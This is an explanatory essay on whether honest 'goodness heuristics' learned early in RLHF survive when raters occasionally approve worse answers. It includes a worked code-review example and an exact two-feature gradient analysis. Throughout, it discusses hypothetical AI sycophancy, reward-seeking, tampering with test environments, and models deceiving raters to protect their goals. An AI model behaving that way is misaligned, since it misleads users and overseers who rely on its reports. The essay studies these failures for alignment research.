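# Do early goodness heuristics survive training on human approval when approval and goodness rarely disagree?

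## What a model can learn from human ratings: being good or being approved of

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it mainly on large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People compare the model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to give more answers like those.

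A model trained on human ratings may learn to choose answers because they are true and useful, or because raters tend to reward such answers. Both tendencies lead to the same answer whenever the raters judge well, which is most of the time, so a developer who looks only at the answers will rarely find out which one the model has.

### How training on ratings works

Human rating comes late in training. Developers first pretrain the model by repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. A model that predicts text well has learned grammar, facts and some programming. It has also learned a good deal about people, including what they tend to believe and where they tend to go wrong, because people wrote the text.

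RLHF then has three stages in the standard version, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out. Developers begin by fine-tuning the pretrained model on examples of good answers, so that it responds to a request instead of merely continuing the text. Next, the model writes several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. The usual recipe links scores to comparisons with a formula for the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, where r_A and r_B are the two scores:

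P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A leads by two points, its chance is about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible.

In the last stage, the assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that grows as the assistant drifts from an earlier version of itself. In practice, they repeat the cycle with fresh ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a book-length introduction, treats RLHF as one part of "post-training." Post-training now also includes rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests.

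Training adjusts the model in gradient steps. A neural network is, for this purpose, a very long list of numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. For each number, the algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering it slightly would have improved the score, and by how much. It then moves every number a little in the direction that helps, with the largest moves for the numbers that have the most effect. Training consists of a great many of these steps, each of which changes almost nothing that a user would notice.

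The score depends only on the answer, so two networks that give identical answers for different reasons earn identical rewards. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, illustrated this in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (2021) with an invented kind of object, the "thneeb". All the thneebs in the training pictures are red and share a shape. When they must then choose between an object of the right shape in another colour and a red object of the wrong shape, most people go by shape and neural networks usually go by colour, although both rules fit every training picture.

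### Two ways to earn the same ratings

Human ratings can be ambiguous in the same way. One thing a model can learn from them is a goodness heuristic, a tendency to choose outputs for the features that make them good (true, helpful, harmless), regardless of who is rating. This tendency need not amount to a theory of ethics. It could be little more than a few working rules such as "report the bugs you find" and "don't invent sources".

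The model can also learn approval prediction, or rater-modelling, which means choosing outputs by predicting what the raters will reward. This is different from the reward model, a separate network that developers build to predict approval and use during training. Nobody designs the assistant's internal computation by hand, and it is an open question whether the assistant learns to predict approval there too.

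A case from code review shows the difference. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) discusses a short Python task, which is to write a function that opens a file only if it lies inside a folder called "/safedir". An obvious solution checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". This looks right but is insecure, because the path of a neighbouring folder called "/safedir_old" starts with the same characters, and a link placed inside the permitted folder can lead out of it.

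Suppose an assistant has to review this code, and the rater doesn't know about the flaw. One review calls the function clean and correct and suggests a clearer variable name. Another warns that the check is unsafe. The rater tries a path in an unrelated folder, sees the function reject it, decides the warning was a false alarm, and prefers the friendly review. An assistant using a goodness heuristic would favour the warning, while one predicting approval would favour the friendly review.

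On most code the two would agree. If a function returns the wrong variable or crashes on an empty list, the rater can see the problem once the review points it out, and will reward the review for doing so. The two would also agree on the "/safedir" function if the rater were a security engineer. In principle, we could therefore tell them apart by changing the rater while keeping the code the same, since only approval prediction would give a different review.

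The rater in this story is not unusually careless. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers to review code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each review, but they caught fewer of the planted bugs than AI critics did. Some reviewers didn't know the software library involved, and some bugs were hard to spot. Because the contractors planting the bugs tried to make them subtle, the result is good evidence that competent paid reviewers miss mistakes, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary rating work.

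A training case like the "/safedir" review, in which the output the raters approve of is not the good one, is a disagreement case.

### Christiano's two policies and Cotra's job applicants

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems honest and safe, drew this distinction in two 2021 posts, without presenting it as new. In one of them, *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, he imagines an AI that makes money for its owner and also answers questions about what is happening in the world. Its developers train the question-answering in the simplest way, on questions that people can answer reliably. They hope the AI learns to answer honestly to the best of its ability, which Christiano calls the intended policy. But an AI that had learned to predict how a human would answer would do just as well on those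 questions.

The difference shows on a question that people can't answer. Say the AI has bought a stock because it worked out, from signs of long talks between executives, that a merger is coming. If its owner asks why it bought the stock, an AI following the intended policy tells them about the merger, while an AI that predicts human answers gives the explanation that someone who hadn't noticed the talks would give.

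Christiano calls the broader failure the instrumental policy. A model with this policy answers well only because good answers lower its training loss (the measure of error that training reduces), and it stops answering well where they no longer do. Predicting a human's answer is one form of this policy. More recent writing, such as Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), uses the term "reward-seeking" for any reasoning about how a person or program will grade an output, followed by acting to score well. Approval prediction is reward-seeking in which people do the grading.

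Christiano gave two reasons to worry that a model would learn the instrumental policy. First, if the training data contain predictable errors, a model that reproduces them fits the data better than an honest one. Second, a model that already has to predict people for other purposes can reuse that ability, but it may have to learn a new one to put its own knowledge into plain language. Removing the errors would address only the first reason. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* discusses the Alignment Research Center's later work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge, in which a "human simulator" corresponds to approval prediction. It points out that a set of flawless answers gives an AI no reason to favour the truth over what the questioner believes.

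In the companion post, *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021), Christiano proposed a test using a language model already trained on plenty of French and English text. Researchers would train it to answer questions in English about French grammar and the meanings of French words, which a supervisor can check in a textbook and a dictionary. They would then ask it about tone, for instance whether the writer sounds angry or sad, and have bilingual speakers mark the answers. The model already uses tone to predict text, so the test measures whether it also uses that information to answer the questions. Christiano guessed that the plain version would fail, and thought it more promising to penalise answers about tone that weren't even plausible. The remaining models would either answer truthfully or give false answers that sound plausible. Christiano did not expect the language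 models of 2021 to show the instrumental policy, and thought they were more likely to fail in less interesting ways.

Cotra's 2021 essay made a similar contrast between job applicants. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, using only interviews and work trials that the child designs. Some applicants are Saints, who want to look after the child's long-term interests. Others are Sycophants, who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term. (There are also Schemers, who raise a different problem because they behave well only to get the job and then pursue their own plans.) A child who can't tell a sound business strategy from one that merely sounds good may well hire a Sycophant.

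Sycophants correspond closely to approval prediction, but Saints are a looser match for the goodness heuristic. A Saint has goals and cares about outcomes years away, while a model with a goodness heuristic may only have a reliable tendency to flag the bug. That tendency is less to hope for than a Saint's goals, but it is easier for training to produce early.

### Why it matters which one the model learned

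The difference between being good and being approved of matters even when both produce the same answers in training, because that agreement depends on the raters' competence. Developers can choose training tasks that raters are able to judge, but users don't choose their questions that way. They bring an assistant the contract they can't follow or the program too long to read, and they rely on it most where they are least able to check it. In those cases, an answer is most likely to look good without being good.

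Cotra gives the example of a financial adviser model that earns approval when its customers appear to make a lot of money. It could learn to put their money into Ponzi schemes, which report excellent returns until they collapse. *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an AI that writes a program that seems to work but secretly tampers with the test environment to make its results look better. A supervisor who misses the tampering rewards the AI. Asking the AI whether the program is safe helps only if it answers honestly, and Karnofsky saw no clear way to train for honest answers rather than answers that seem honest to the best available judges.

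*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about how training selects among possible motives, discusses newer systems that exploit flaws in their grading. This behaviour might come from a coherent drive to score well, or from a patchwork of narrower habits that happened to pay off in training. A capable model with the coherent drive would look for new ways to score well as they became available, including ways that nobody had seen in training. A model with the patchwork would be much less likely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently, so the same behaviour is more worrying when it comes from the coherent drive.

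### The disagreement rate

How much the ratings themselves favour approval prediction depends on how often raters get things wrong. The disagreement rate, ε (epsilon), is the fraction of training cases in which approval and goodness disagree.

If a model trains on 10,000 ratings, each a choice between two answers, and the rater picks the better answer in 9,900 of them and the worse one in 100, as in the "/safedir" review, then ε = 100/10,000, or 1%. These numbers are illustrative, and the true rate surely varies a lot between tasks. Outsiders have little data for estimating it. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had come with fully open human preference data as of 2026, and collecting such data well can cost hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

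A goodness heuristic that always finds the better answer matches the raters 9,900 times out of 10,000. Approval prediction can match all 10,000 if all 100 rater mistakes are systematic, meaning that a model could predict them from the case. For example, raters who don't know about the flaw in the path check will repeatedly prefer the friendly review, and a model can learn that pattern. It can't predict random errors, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, so any random errors among the 100 reduce approval prediction's advantage.

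In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Cotra argues that honesty can at best earn as much reward as "playing the training game", and only if training contains no case in which the model could see that deceiving its raters would earn more. With a few such cases, playing the game earns more reward, and Cotra doubts that honest habits from early in training would survive even a small difference. But training doesn't necessarily produce the behavior that earns the most reward. In the example, a model that already has a good enough goodness heuristic gives the answer that raters reward on 99% of the ratings, so any push towards approval prediction has to come from the remaining 100.

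## The argument that an early goodness heuristic keeps its place

A hundred disagreements between approval and goodness in 10,000 cases may be too few to displace an early goodness heuristic. By the time a model can predict its raters well enough to exploit their mistakes, it may have been rewarded for good answers over a long stretch of training. If a goodness heuristic produces those answers, it formed first and already accounts for most of the rewarded behaviour.

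The argument that an early goodness heuristic keeps its place relies on path dependence: the final model depends on the order in which it learned things, as well as on the data and the objective. Two code-reviewing assistants could train on the same ratings and still turn out differently because one learned to find bugs before it learned to predict what its raters would approve of, and the other learned these skills in the opposite order.

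### The steps of the argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A goodness heuristic forms before the model can make use of approval prediction.
2. The heuristic fits nearly all the feedback.
3. The better it fits, the weaker the gradient pressure, which is the size and direction of the change that training makes to a given part of the model at a given moment.
4. The pressure that remains is too weak to build approval prediction, or to recruit for it abilities that the model already has.
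5. So the goodness heuristic still governs the model's answers when training ends.

In the code reviewer example, the assistant can already spot plain mistakes early in RLHF, and its raters reward it for pointing them out. Hundreds of these comparisons strengthen whatever in the network leads from noticing a bug to reporting it. When the "/safedir" function eventually comes up, the assistant warns about the path check, the rater prefers the friendly review, and training nudges the network away from such warnings. But the next several dozen comparisons mostly reward reporting bugs again. If the argument is right, the assistant still reports bugs at the end of training, including some that its raters would rather not have heard about.

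Cotra described a version of this argument in the *Appendices* to her 2022 essay, where she explained why it hadn't persuaded her. In her version, a young model that tries to get reward through a clever hack does it clumsily, and its trainers catch and penalise it. The model might learn a general dislike of clever hacks and keep it after becoming skilled enough to get away with them. Cotra compares this to the way children learn not to steal. Adults teach them the rule when they are easy to catch, and most children grow up to be adults who don't steal even when nobody is looking.

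### Which tendency comes first

Premise 1 is false if, when human rating begins, a model can already predict how raters will judge its answers and use those predictions to choose what to say. Cotra thinks this is a real possibility. Unlike an impressionable child, a pretrained model has read an enormous amount about people and perhaps many papers on reinforcement learning. It may understand what reward is before it has received any, and she suggests that it could start trying to maximise reward almost at once.

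Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose expect AI models to learn human values early. In a passage from their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they argue that human values can't be very complex, since nearly everyone in a society shares them and children pick them up within a few years. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that an AI can work out what people want without caring about it. Pope replied underneath that the essay's point was about what a model bases its decisions on. Pope thinks human values are easy to learn and easy to connect to decisions, so a model that grows steadily more capable will be aligned before it is capable enough to be dangerous.

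That would support premise 1 if values were easier to learn than what earns approval. But children also learn within a few years what pleases their parents. The comparison is a reason to expect both tendencies early, and it doesn't settle which would come to guide a model's answers.

David Wheaton argues that the usual order of training favours the intended goal. A pretrained model already has concepts such as following directions and respecting ethical limits, and from the first day of fine-tuning developers can tell it in plain language what they want. Training then only has to connect the model's decisions to those concepts. Long-term goals are much harder to train and should develop later. A deceptively aligned model has some other long-term goal and behaves well in training so that it can pursue that goal once oversight ends. Wheaton concludes that deceptive alignment has less than a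 1% chance of arising by default.

Wheaton's argument supports the goodness heuristic less than it seems to, because it explicitly excludes models that exploit their raters' biases to earn reward. It favors the intended goal over long-term scheming, but not over approval prediction. A pretrained model also has the concept of a person marking its work, and training could connect its decisions to that concept just as easily.

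The AI researcher Sam Marks gives better support for premise 1, even though he was arguing for more worry. In a comment under Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he pointed out that fine-tuning can select for tricking the overseer only once the model is smart enough to do it well. To exploit the rater's mistake about "/safedir", an assistant has to expect that this rater will try one unrelated folder and then stop checking, so it has to know much more than that raters exist. Flattery takes much less knowledge of the rater, and Cotra notes that it works on nearly everyone. So the order that premise 1 requires is more plausible for subtle code than for friendly conversation, where a model may learn to please about as soon as it learns to help.

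Premise 1 therefore remains contested. It is still worth granting for the sake of argument, because the other premises concern whether a goodness heuristic that forms first would last.

### How well the early heuristic fits

Premise 2 is false if raters often approve of answers that aren't good, or if the tendency that forms early isn't a goodness heuristic. Cotra argues for the second possibility. A dislike of clever hacks is only one of many attitudes that would go along with doing well early in training. Others might be "be curious", "avoid sameness", a drive to finish tasks quickly, or some low-level drive with no human counterpart. She sees no good reason to count on the one attitude that people would like a model to have. In the main essay, though, Cotra allows that a drive to help people is likelier than an arbitrary goal such as making paperclips, because helping would have raised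 reward early on.

This objection is stronger against a moral sentiment than against a modest working rule. Curiosity may help an assistant find bugs, but it doesn't lead the assistant to report them, so a model guided by curiosity alone would lose many comparisons and training would keep changing it. A model that followed the rule "report the bugs you find" would win nearly all of them. The argument still works if a model learns other things before the goodness heuristic, as long as the heuristic is the first to fit the ratings well.

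But a good fit to the ratings doesn't show that the model has learned goodness. In Marks's example, a model knows that its overseers have a thumbs-up button, and so far in fine-tuning they have pressed it exactly when they were happy. The model could come to value happy people or button presses, and Marks doesn't think it's obvious which. Both are fairly simple ideas for a model that knows a lot about the world. Since the ratings fit both equally well, the outcome depends on which one the network learns more easily.

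How well the heuristic fits the ratings also depends on how varied the training is. Cotra thinks developers could conceivably design a narrow set of tasks on which being helpful, honest and harmless always earned the most reward, though it would be difficult. On a broad set with many unfamiliar or tricky situations, a fixed rule such as "do something reasonable" fails more often, and a model gains more by working out what would score well in each case. Developers of general assistants want the broad set, so they may get a heuristic that fits 99% of the ratings on code review but a much smaller share on, say, political questions, where raters' own opinions affect their ratings.

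### What the remaining pressure can do

Premise 3 is the least disputed, because training has little to correct when the model's answers already win approval. It could fail if the few cases of disagreement carried unusually large rewards, or if the training algorithm amplified small signals. How quickly the training pressure shrinks has to be calculated.

Most of the disagreement concerns premise 4, which is false if even a small push is enough to displace the heuristic. A model that already understands its raters might need only a slight change for that understanding to start steering its answers. The push could also grow. Cotra points out that if a model tries a trick once, even as an experiment, and it earns reward, training strengthens whatever led the model to try it, so the model tries it more often. She was discussing security holes, such as a model editing the record of its work before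 the raters see it. The same loop could reinforce friendly reviews when raters prefer them to warnings, so the push could grow while the disagreement rate stayed at 1%.

Cotra's main objection depends on how much training rewards deception. She has in mind "consistent and significant rewards for deception", and she expects them to be significant because people have large blind spots. She grants that if always being honest were rewarded almost as much as playing the training game, training might still produce honesty because it is more natural to learn, though she calls this far from certain. An assistant that loses 100 comparisons in 10,000 by being honest seems to be in roughly that position.

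The main essay is stricter: a single visible chance to gain from deception is enough to stop honesty from tying on reward. Cotra suspects that even with a tie, training would more likely produce a model that plays the training game, though she doesn't defend this in the essay. The tie condition is hard to dispute as a claim about which strategy scores best. But the incumbency argument is about how close training gets to the best score, so someone who makes it can accept the condition and still expect honesty to last.

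Cotra replies that people who expect a powerful model to pass up available reward are claiming to know a particular way in which gradient descent falls short. She would want to see researchers predict such shortfalls correctly many times. For example, they might take a model that demonstrably recognises the colour red, reward it for approaching red objects, and correctly predict that it will approach purple ones instead. This standard is demanding but fair. In the incumbency argument, the shortfall at least has a proposed cause, what the model learned first, and researchers can vary that in an experiment.

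Marks objects that even if human values are easy to learn and neural networks are naturally inclined to learn them, this doesn't help if training systematically rewards looking good over being good. Marks allows one exception, early stopping, in which developers could end fine-tuning before the model has learned to deceive its overseers. But Marks wants a stronger argument that the model would be robustly aligned by then.

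According to the incumbency argument, developers in effect get early stopping without having to arrange it. If rare disagreements between approval and goodness change the model slowly enough, an ordinary training run ends before they displace the goodness heuristic. Marks's objection doesn't refute this, but it does show that the argument lacks an estimate of how long displacement takes.

One of Pope and Belrose's own arguments is also a problem for the claim that the goodness heuristic keeps its place. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* quotes another passage in which they say that if an AI were secretly planning murder, gradient descent would dismantle the circuitry behind the plan and turn it into something that improved performance. Marks agrees that this kind of training makes it harder for a network to keep any thinking that doesn't help it earn reward. This protects the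 goodness heuristic on 9,900 of the ratings, but on the other 100 the circuitry that produces the warning reduces reward, so gradient descent can dismantle that too. Anyone who relies on training to remove hidden plots has to explain why it wouldn't also remove honesty that raters dislike, and the best available explanation is that honesty earns reward in nearly every other case.

Some evidence suggests that later training leaves earlier habits in place. Marks notes that a little adversarial prompting can get assistants to say racist things, even though developers try to make them refuse. He attributes this partly to drives that the models keep from pretraining, such as producing text that looks like a plausible web page. This shows that an early tendency can survive, but mainly on inputs that fine-tuning seldom covered. Cases where approval and goodness disagree are a harder test, because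 fine-tuning does cover them and attaches a reward.

### Slower, not in this run, or never

People who accept the premises can still draw conclusions of different strengths. The most cautious is that a model with a goodness heuristic takes longer to become an approval predictor than a model without one. A stronger conclusion is that approval prediction doesn't replace the heuristic within a realistic training run. The strongest is that it never does, however long training lasts.

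Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model without an early goodness heuristic would become an approval predictor after 50,000 ratings, and that a model with one would do so after five million. The heuristic would make the change take a hundred times as many ratings. It would survive if developers stopped training at one million ratings, but not if they continued to ten million.

The middle conclusion therefore depends on where a training run ends, which isn't entirely clear. Cotra's 2022 essay describes a single long run for simplicity, but she expected developers to train and improve large models continuously over many years, with no real line between using one model and training the next. A heuristic that would survive one round of ratings might then have to survive dozens. If developers instead start each new model afresh from pretraining, a heuristic would only have to survive the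 rounds used to train that model.

Weak pressure doesn't guarantee that the goodness heuristic will never be replaced, because small pushes in the same direction add up unless something cancels them. Replacement would be ruled out only if the pressure were exactly zero or if there were a barrier, meaning that every small step towards approval prediction lowered the score even though the finished ability would raise it. A crude model of the raters might create such a barrier by mispredicting what they approve of and worsening answers that the goodness heuristic had been getting right.

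Wheaton's case against deceptive alignment relies on a barrier of this sort. Deceptive alignment needs both a long-term goal and an understanding of the training process, and neither improves the score without the other. Gradient descent adjusts each part of the network for its immediate effect, so Wheaton expects it to build neither. Approval prediction is easier to learn in stages. An assistant that learns one fact about its raters, such as that they distrust warnings they can't reproduce, wins some comparisons it used to lose. The barrier may still exist for some tasks, but nobody has shown that it is general, and there is little other support for the claim that replacement never happens.

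The heuristic could also disappear for a reason unrelated to cases where approval and goodness disagree. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* raises the possibility that, as training makes a model more capable, gradient descent may replace a messy collection of habits with a more general way of pursuing goals. Many different goals would then score well, and gradient descent doesn't favour keeping the old ones.

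Someone who thinks the early heuristic keeps its place can reply that the new machinery has to develop from the old network in small steps, and that a step that made the answers worse would lower reward in nearly every case. This is a good reason to expect the model to keep giving good answers throughout the change, but a weaker reason to expect it to keep giving them because they are good. All four premises could therefore be true and the conclusion false, if a gain in ability displaced the heuristic even though the raters' mistakes could not.

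### Lasting by default and lasting by design

In the argument so far, the goodness heuristic lasts only because training doesn't push hard enough to remove it. Under this passive incumbency, the model does nothing to keep the heuristic and needn't know that it is in training. A model could also protect its values deliberately, by working out how training would change them and acting to prevent that.

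Pope and Belrose predict that an AI which learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful. This relies on the AI deliberately protecting its values. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* accepts the prediction for an AI that is smart and coherent enough to do so. The heuristic at issue here is a tendency to report bugs, which has neither the intelligence nor the coherence to protect itself, so the prediction doesn't apply to it.

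Cotra's essay shows a problem that could arise if a model deliberately protected its goal. Suppose a model acquired the goal of helping people. If it acted on that goal openly, it would sometimes lose reward, and training would constantly push it away from the goal, or at least from acting on it. To keep the goal through a long training run, it would have to behave exactly as if its goal were reward, which includes misleading its raters whenever that earned more reward. Its behaviour would then be no evidence of its goal, since a model with a quite different goal would behave the same way.

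The two kinds of assistant respond differently to the "/safedir" review. An assistant with a passive goodness heuristic gives the warning and gets the lower rating, and training then changes it slightly. An assistant that is protecting its values works out that the warning would lower its rating, so it gives the friendly review, just as an approval predictor would. The passive kind is more honest but also more vulnerable to training, since every case where approval and goodness disagree trains against its heuristic and it does nothing to resist.

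## How much training pressure rare disagreements leave

According to premise 3 of the incumbency argument, the pressure on a model shrinks as its early heuristic fits the ratings better. According to premise 4, the remaining pressure is too weak to introduce approval prediction. Both are quantitative claims that are hard to test in a large language model, but two very small models of training can be solved exactly, one that learns from labelled comparisons and one that learns from reward. They mostly support premise 3. In these models, whether premise 4 holds depends on how long training lasts and how well the network can already predict its raters' approval.

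### Gradient starvation

The mechanism behind premise 3 is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2018) coined the term. Neural network classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss that falls towards zero as the network gives the correct label a higher probability. An example that the network already gets right with confidence therefore produces almost no gradient. If one feature is enough to get most examples right, those examples stop contributing once the network has learned it, so other features that also predict the label receive little training.

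Tachet des Combes and colleagues brightened every dog photograph and darkened every cat photograph, then trained a network to tell the animals apart. It scored 100% on new pictures altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, worse than guessing. The training pictures still contained whiskers and outlines, but brightness alone was enough to classify every one correctly.

They also proved a limit for a small network. Suppose every example of a class has one feature, and 10% of them also have a second, equally reliable feature. If training stops once the network is 99.99% confident about every example, its confidence on an input with only the second feature is at most 72%. If the second feature appears in only 1% of examples, the limit is 52%.

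Approval prediction differs from the whiskers because approval and goodness sometimes disagree, while the whiskers never contradicted the brightness. A network that ignored the whiskers therefore lost nothing in training. An assistant that already reports bugs gets nearly all its ratings right, but it loses every disagreement case if it doesn't use what it knows about its raters, so some training pressure to learn about them remains.

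*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) discusses a thought experiment in which a network studies a chess book where a red arrow marks the best move in each position. Once the network can read the arrows, it has no incentive to learn chess. For the analogy to fit the incumbency argument, the network must instead learn chess first and then have no incentive to learn about arrows. One arrow in a hundred must also mark a poor move, and the network's score must depend on matching the arrows. A network that plays good chess then loses marks on those positions, and can win them back only by reading the arrows.

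Pezeshki and colleagues give gradient starvation a formal definition. Each feature i has a strength s_i, which measures how prominent it is in the network's initial representation of the data. The finished network has a response z_i* to it, which measures how much the outputs rely on it at the point where training has nothing left to improve. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

The theorem is that making feature i stronger leaves the trained network relying less on feature j when the two features overlap across the training examples and one is stronger than the other. The proof assumes two classes, two features with a slight overlap, and some weight decay (a penalty on large weights). It also assumes a network so wide that its output stays a linear function of its parameters throughout training.

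The theorem supports premise 3 less directly than its name suggests, because it compares finished networks trained on data in which the features had different strengths, not the order in which networks learn features. Under its assumptions, the loss has a single lowest point, where a network would end up whichever feature it learned first. A strong feature can crowd out a weak one in this setting, but learning a feature early gives it no lasting advantage.

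One of their experiments is closer to the case of rare disagreements. They trained a network on 162,000 photographs of celebrities to tell blond hair from dark. Most of the blond people pictured were women, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the photographs. The network correctly labelled 94.6% of new photographs overall but only 40.4% of those showing blond men. So it still relied on gender despite nearly 1,400 training photographs of blond men, a share close to the 1% in the code-review example. That favours the incumbency argument, although the network may have learned to label many of those photographs correctly by memorising them, which would have removed their training pressure without changing how it treated new ones.

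In another of their experiments, the network relied on the better predictor. The task was to sort coloured images of handwritten digits. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so the shape of a digit could predict its label at most 75% of the time, while colour predicted it 80% to 90% of the time. Ordinary training produced a network that relied so heavily on colour that it scored 23.7% when the researchers reversed the link between colour and label. Approval prediction would correspond to colour here, because it fits the labels better than goodness does. But colour is also much easier to learn than shape, so this experiment can't show whether the network relied on colour because it fit the labels better or because it was easier to learn.

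### A model with two features

A logistic model with two features allows an exact calculation. Each training case is a comparison between answers A and B, and the label is whichever one the raters approved. The feature g is +1 if A is the better answer and −1 if B is. The feature a is +1 if a prediction of the raters favours A and −1 if it favours B. The model has a weight for each feature and computes

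P(raters choose A) = σ(w_g·g + w_a·a), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

The standard reward model uses this formula to link scores to preferences, except that here the weighted sum replaces the difference between the two scores. The feature a always matches the label, which assumes that all the raters' mistakes are systematic. The feature g fails to match it at the disagreement rate ε.

If the model first trains on g alone, the weight on g rises until the model's confidence equals its accuracy, at w_g = ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 1%, w_g is ln 99, or about 4.6, and the model gives the better answer a 99% chance of approval.

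Once the model can use a as well, each case pushes w_a upwards by the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. In the earlier example of 10,000 ratings, the 9,900 agreement cases push by 0.01 each and the 100 disagreement cases push by 0.99 each, so each group contributes a total of 99. The average push over all the ratings is 198/10,000, or 0.0198, and the general formula is 2ε(1 − ε). If the model had started with both weights at zero, every case would have pushed by 0.5.

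The early heuristic cuts the pressure towards approval prediction about 25-fold, consistent with premise 3. But half of the remaining pressure comes from the 1% of cases where approval and goodness disagree. Gradient starvation reduces the pressure from cases the model already gets right. But the model gets the disagreement cases confidently wrong, so each one exerts about as much pressure as a single case can.

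How long the heuristic lasts depends on the gap between the weights, d = w_g − w_a. In a disagreement case the two features point in opposite directions, so the model sides with goodness while d is positive and with the raters once d is negative. Agreement cases raise both weights equally and leave the gap alone. Disagreement cases raise w_a and lower w_g, so the gap shrinks at the rate

d′ = −2εσ(d)

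Time here is the number of training steps multiplied by the learning rate, the setting for how far each step moves the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, ten steps make one time unit, provided each step averages over a representative sample of cases. While goodness is well ahead, σ(d) is close to 1 and the gap closes at a nearly steady 2ε per unit. Solving the equation from the point where g alone has fitted the ratings gives the time until approval overtakes goodness:

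T = [ln((1 − ε)/ε) + 1 − ε/(1 − ε)] / (2ε)

| Disagreement rate ε | Weight on g at its peak | Initial pressure on a | Time until approval overtakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.18 | 15 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.0198 | 279 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.0020 | 3,950 |

At ε = 1%, the weight on g takes about 12 units to reach half its peak, so displacing the heuristic takes much longer than learning most of it. If raters make a tenth as many mistakes, displacement takes 14 to 18 times as long.

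A developer would notice very little during those 279 units. If the model always picks the likelier answer, it agrees with the raters on 99% of comparisons throughout and on 100% afterwards, and its answers to the other 9,900 comparisons never change.

If both weights in the model had started at zero, approval would have led from the first step, because the disagreement cases favour it. The goodness heuristic's head start therefore delays approval's lead by 279 units. This supports the cautious version of the conclusion, that an early heuristic slows the change.

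### If training continues indefinitely

At ε = 1%, both weights are about 3.2 when the weight on approval, w_a, overtakes the weight on goodness, w_g. After that, w_g keeps falling towards 2.3, exactly half its peak, while w_a grows without limit, though only as the logarithm of time. It would take nearly 50 billion time units for w_a to become ten times as large as w_g. The model never unlearns goodness, but it gives approval more weight wherever the two conflict.

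Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved a general result that covers this case. Their theorem applies to linearly separable data, meaning data for which some weighted sum of the features gives the right label every time. The ratings here are separable because a alone is enough. On such data no finite set of weights minimises the loss, since a little more confidence always lowers it a little further. The weights therefore grow forever, and the theorem describes the direction in which they grow:

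w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning that among weight vectors of the same size, it keeps the hardest case furthest from being misclassified. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the two-feature model, the margin is w_a + w_g on agreement cases and w_a − w_g on disagreement cases. Any weight on g, positive or negative, makes one of these margins smaller, so the maximum-margin solution puts no weight on g and predicts approval alone. The weight of 2.3 left on g therefore belongs to the remainder.

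Neither the starting point nor the disagreement rate affects that direction, provided there are some disagreements. This counts against the heuristic lasting forever in models of this kind. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) gives the same result for gradient flow, the continuous form of training used in the calculation above. According to *Position* (2026), researchers have extended it to homogeneous deep networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. The order of learning may still matter in such networks, because a non-linear network can have many equivalent maximum-margin solutions, as Soudry and colleagues point out. What the network learned first could determine which one it approaches.

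The theorem also shows that the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks extremely slowly, as 1/log t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly growth in the size of the weights, with a slow rotation towards the final direction. When Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier for 4,000 passes through its data, the last 3,600 cut the training loss from 0.002 to 0.00003 but lowered the error on held-out images only from 9.1% to 8.9%.

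However, slow convergence protects the goodness heuristic less than one might expect. Approval decides the disagreement cases as soon as it outweighs goodness even slightly. In the two-feature model, this happens after 279 units, when the weights are still far from their final direction.

### Early stopping, weight decay and Adam

The heuristic survives if training stops before the overtaking time, an exception that Marks allowed. The incumbency argument lacked an estimate of displacement time, and the formula for T gives one for a very simple model.

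Developers would have trouble knowing when to stop training, though. They usually set some data aside and stop when performance on it gets worse. If the same raters labelled that data, it contains the same systematic mistakes as the training data, so performance on it keeps improving as the model shifts from pursuing goodness to pursuing approval. To detect the shift, developers would need cases labelled by better judges, such as the security engineer who would have caught the flaw in the "/safedir" function.

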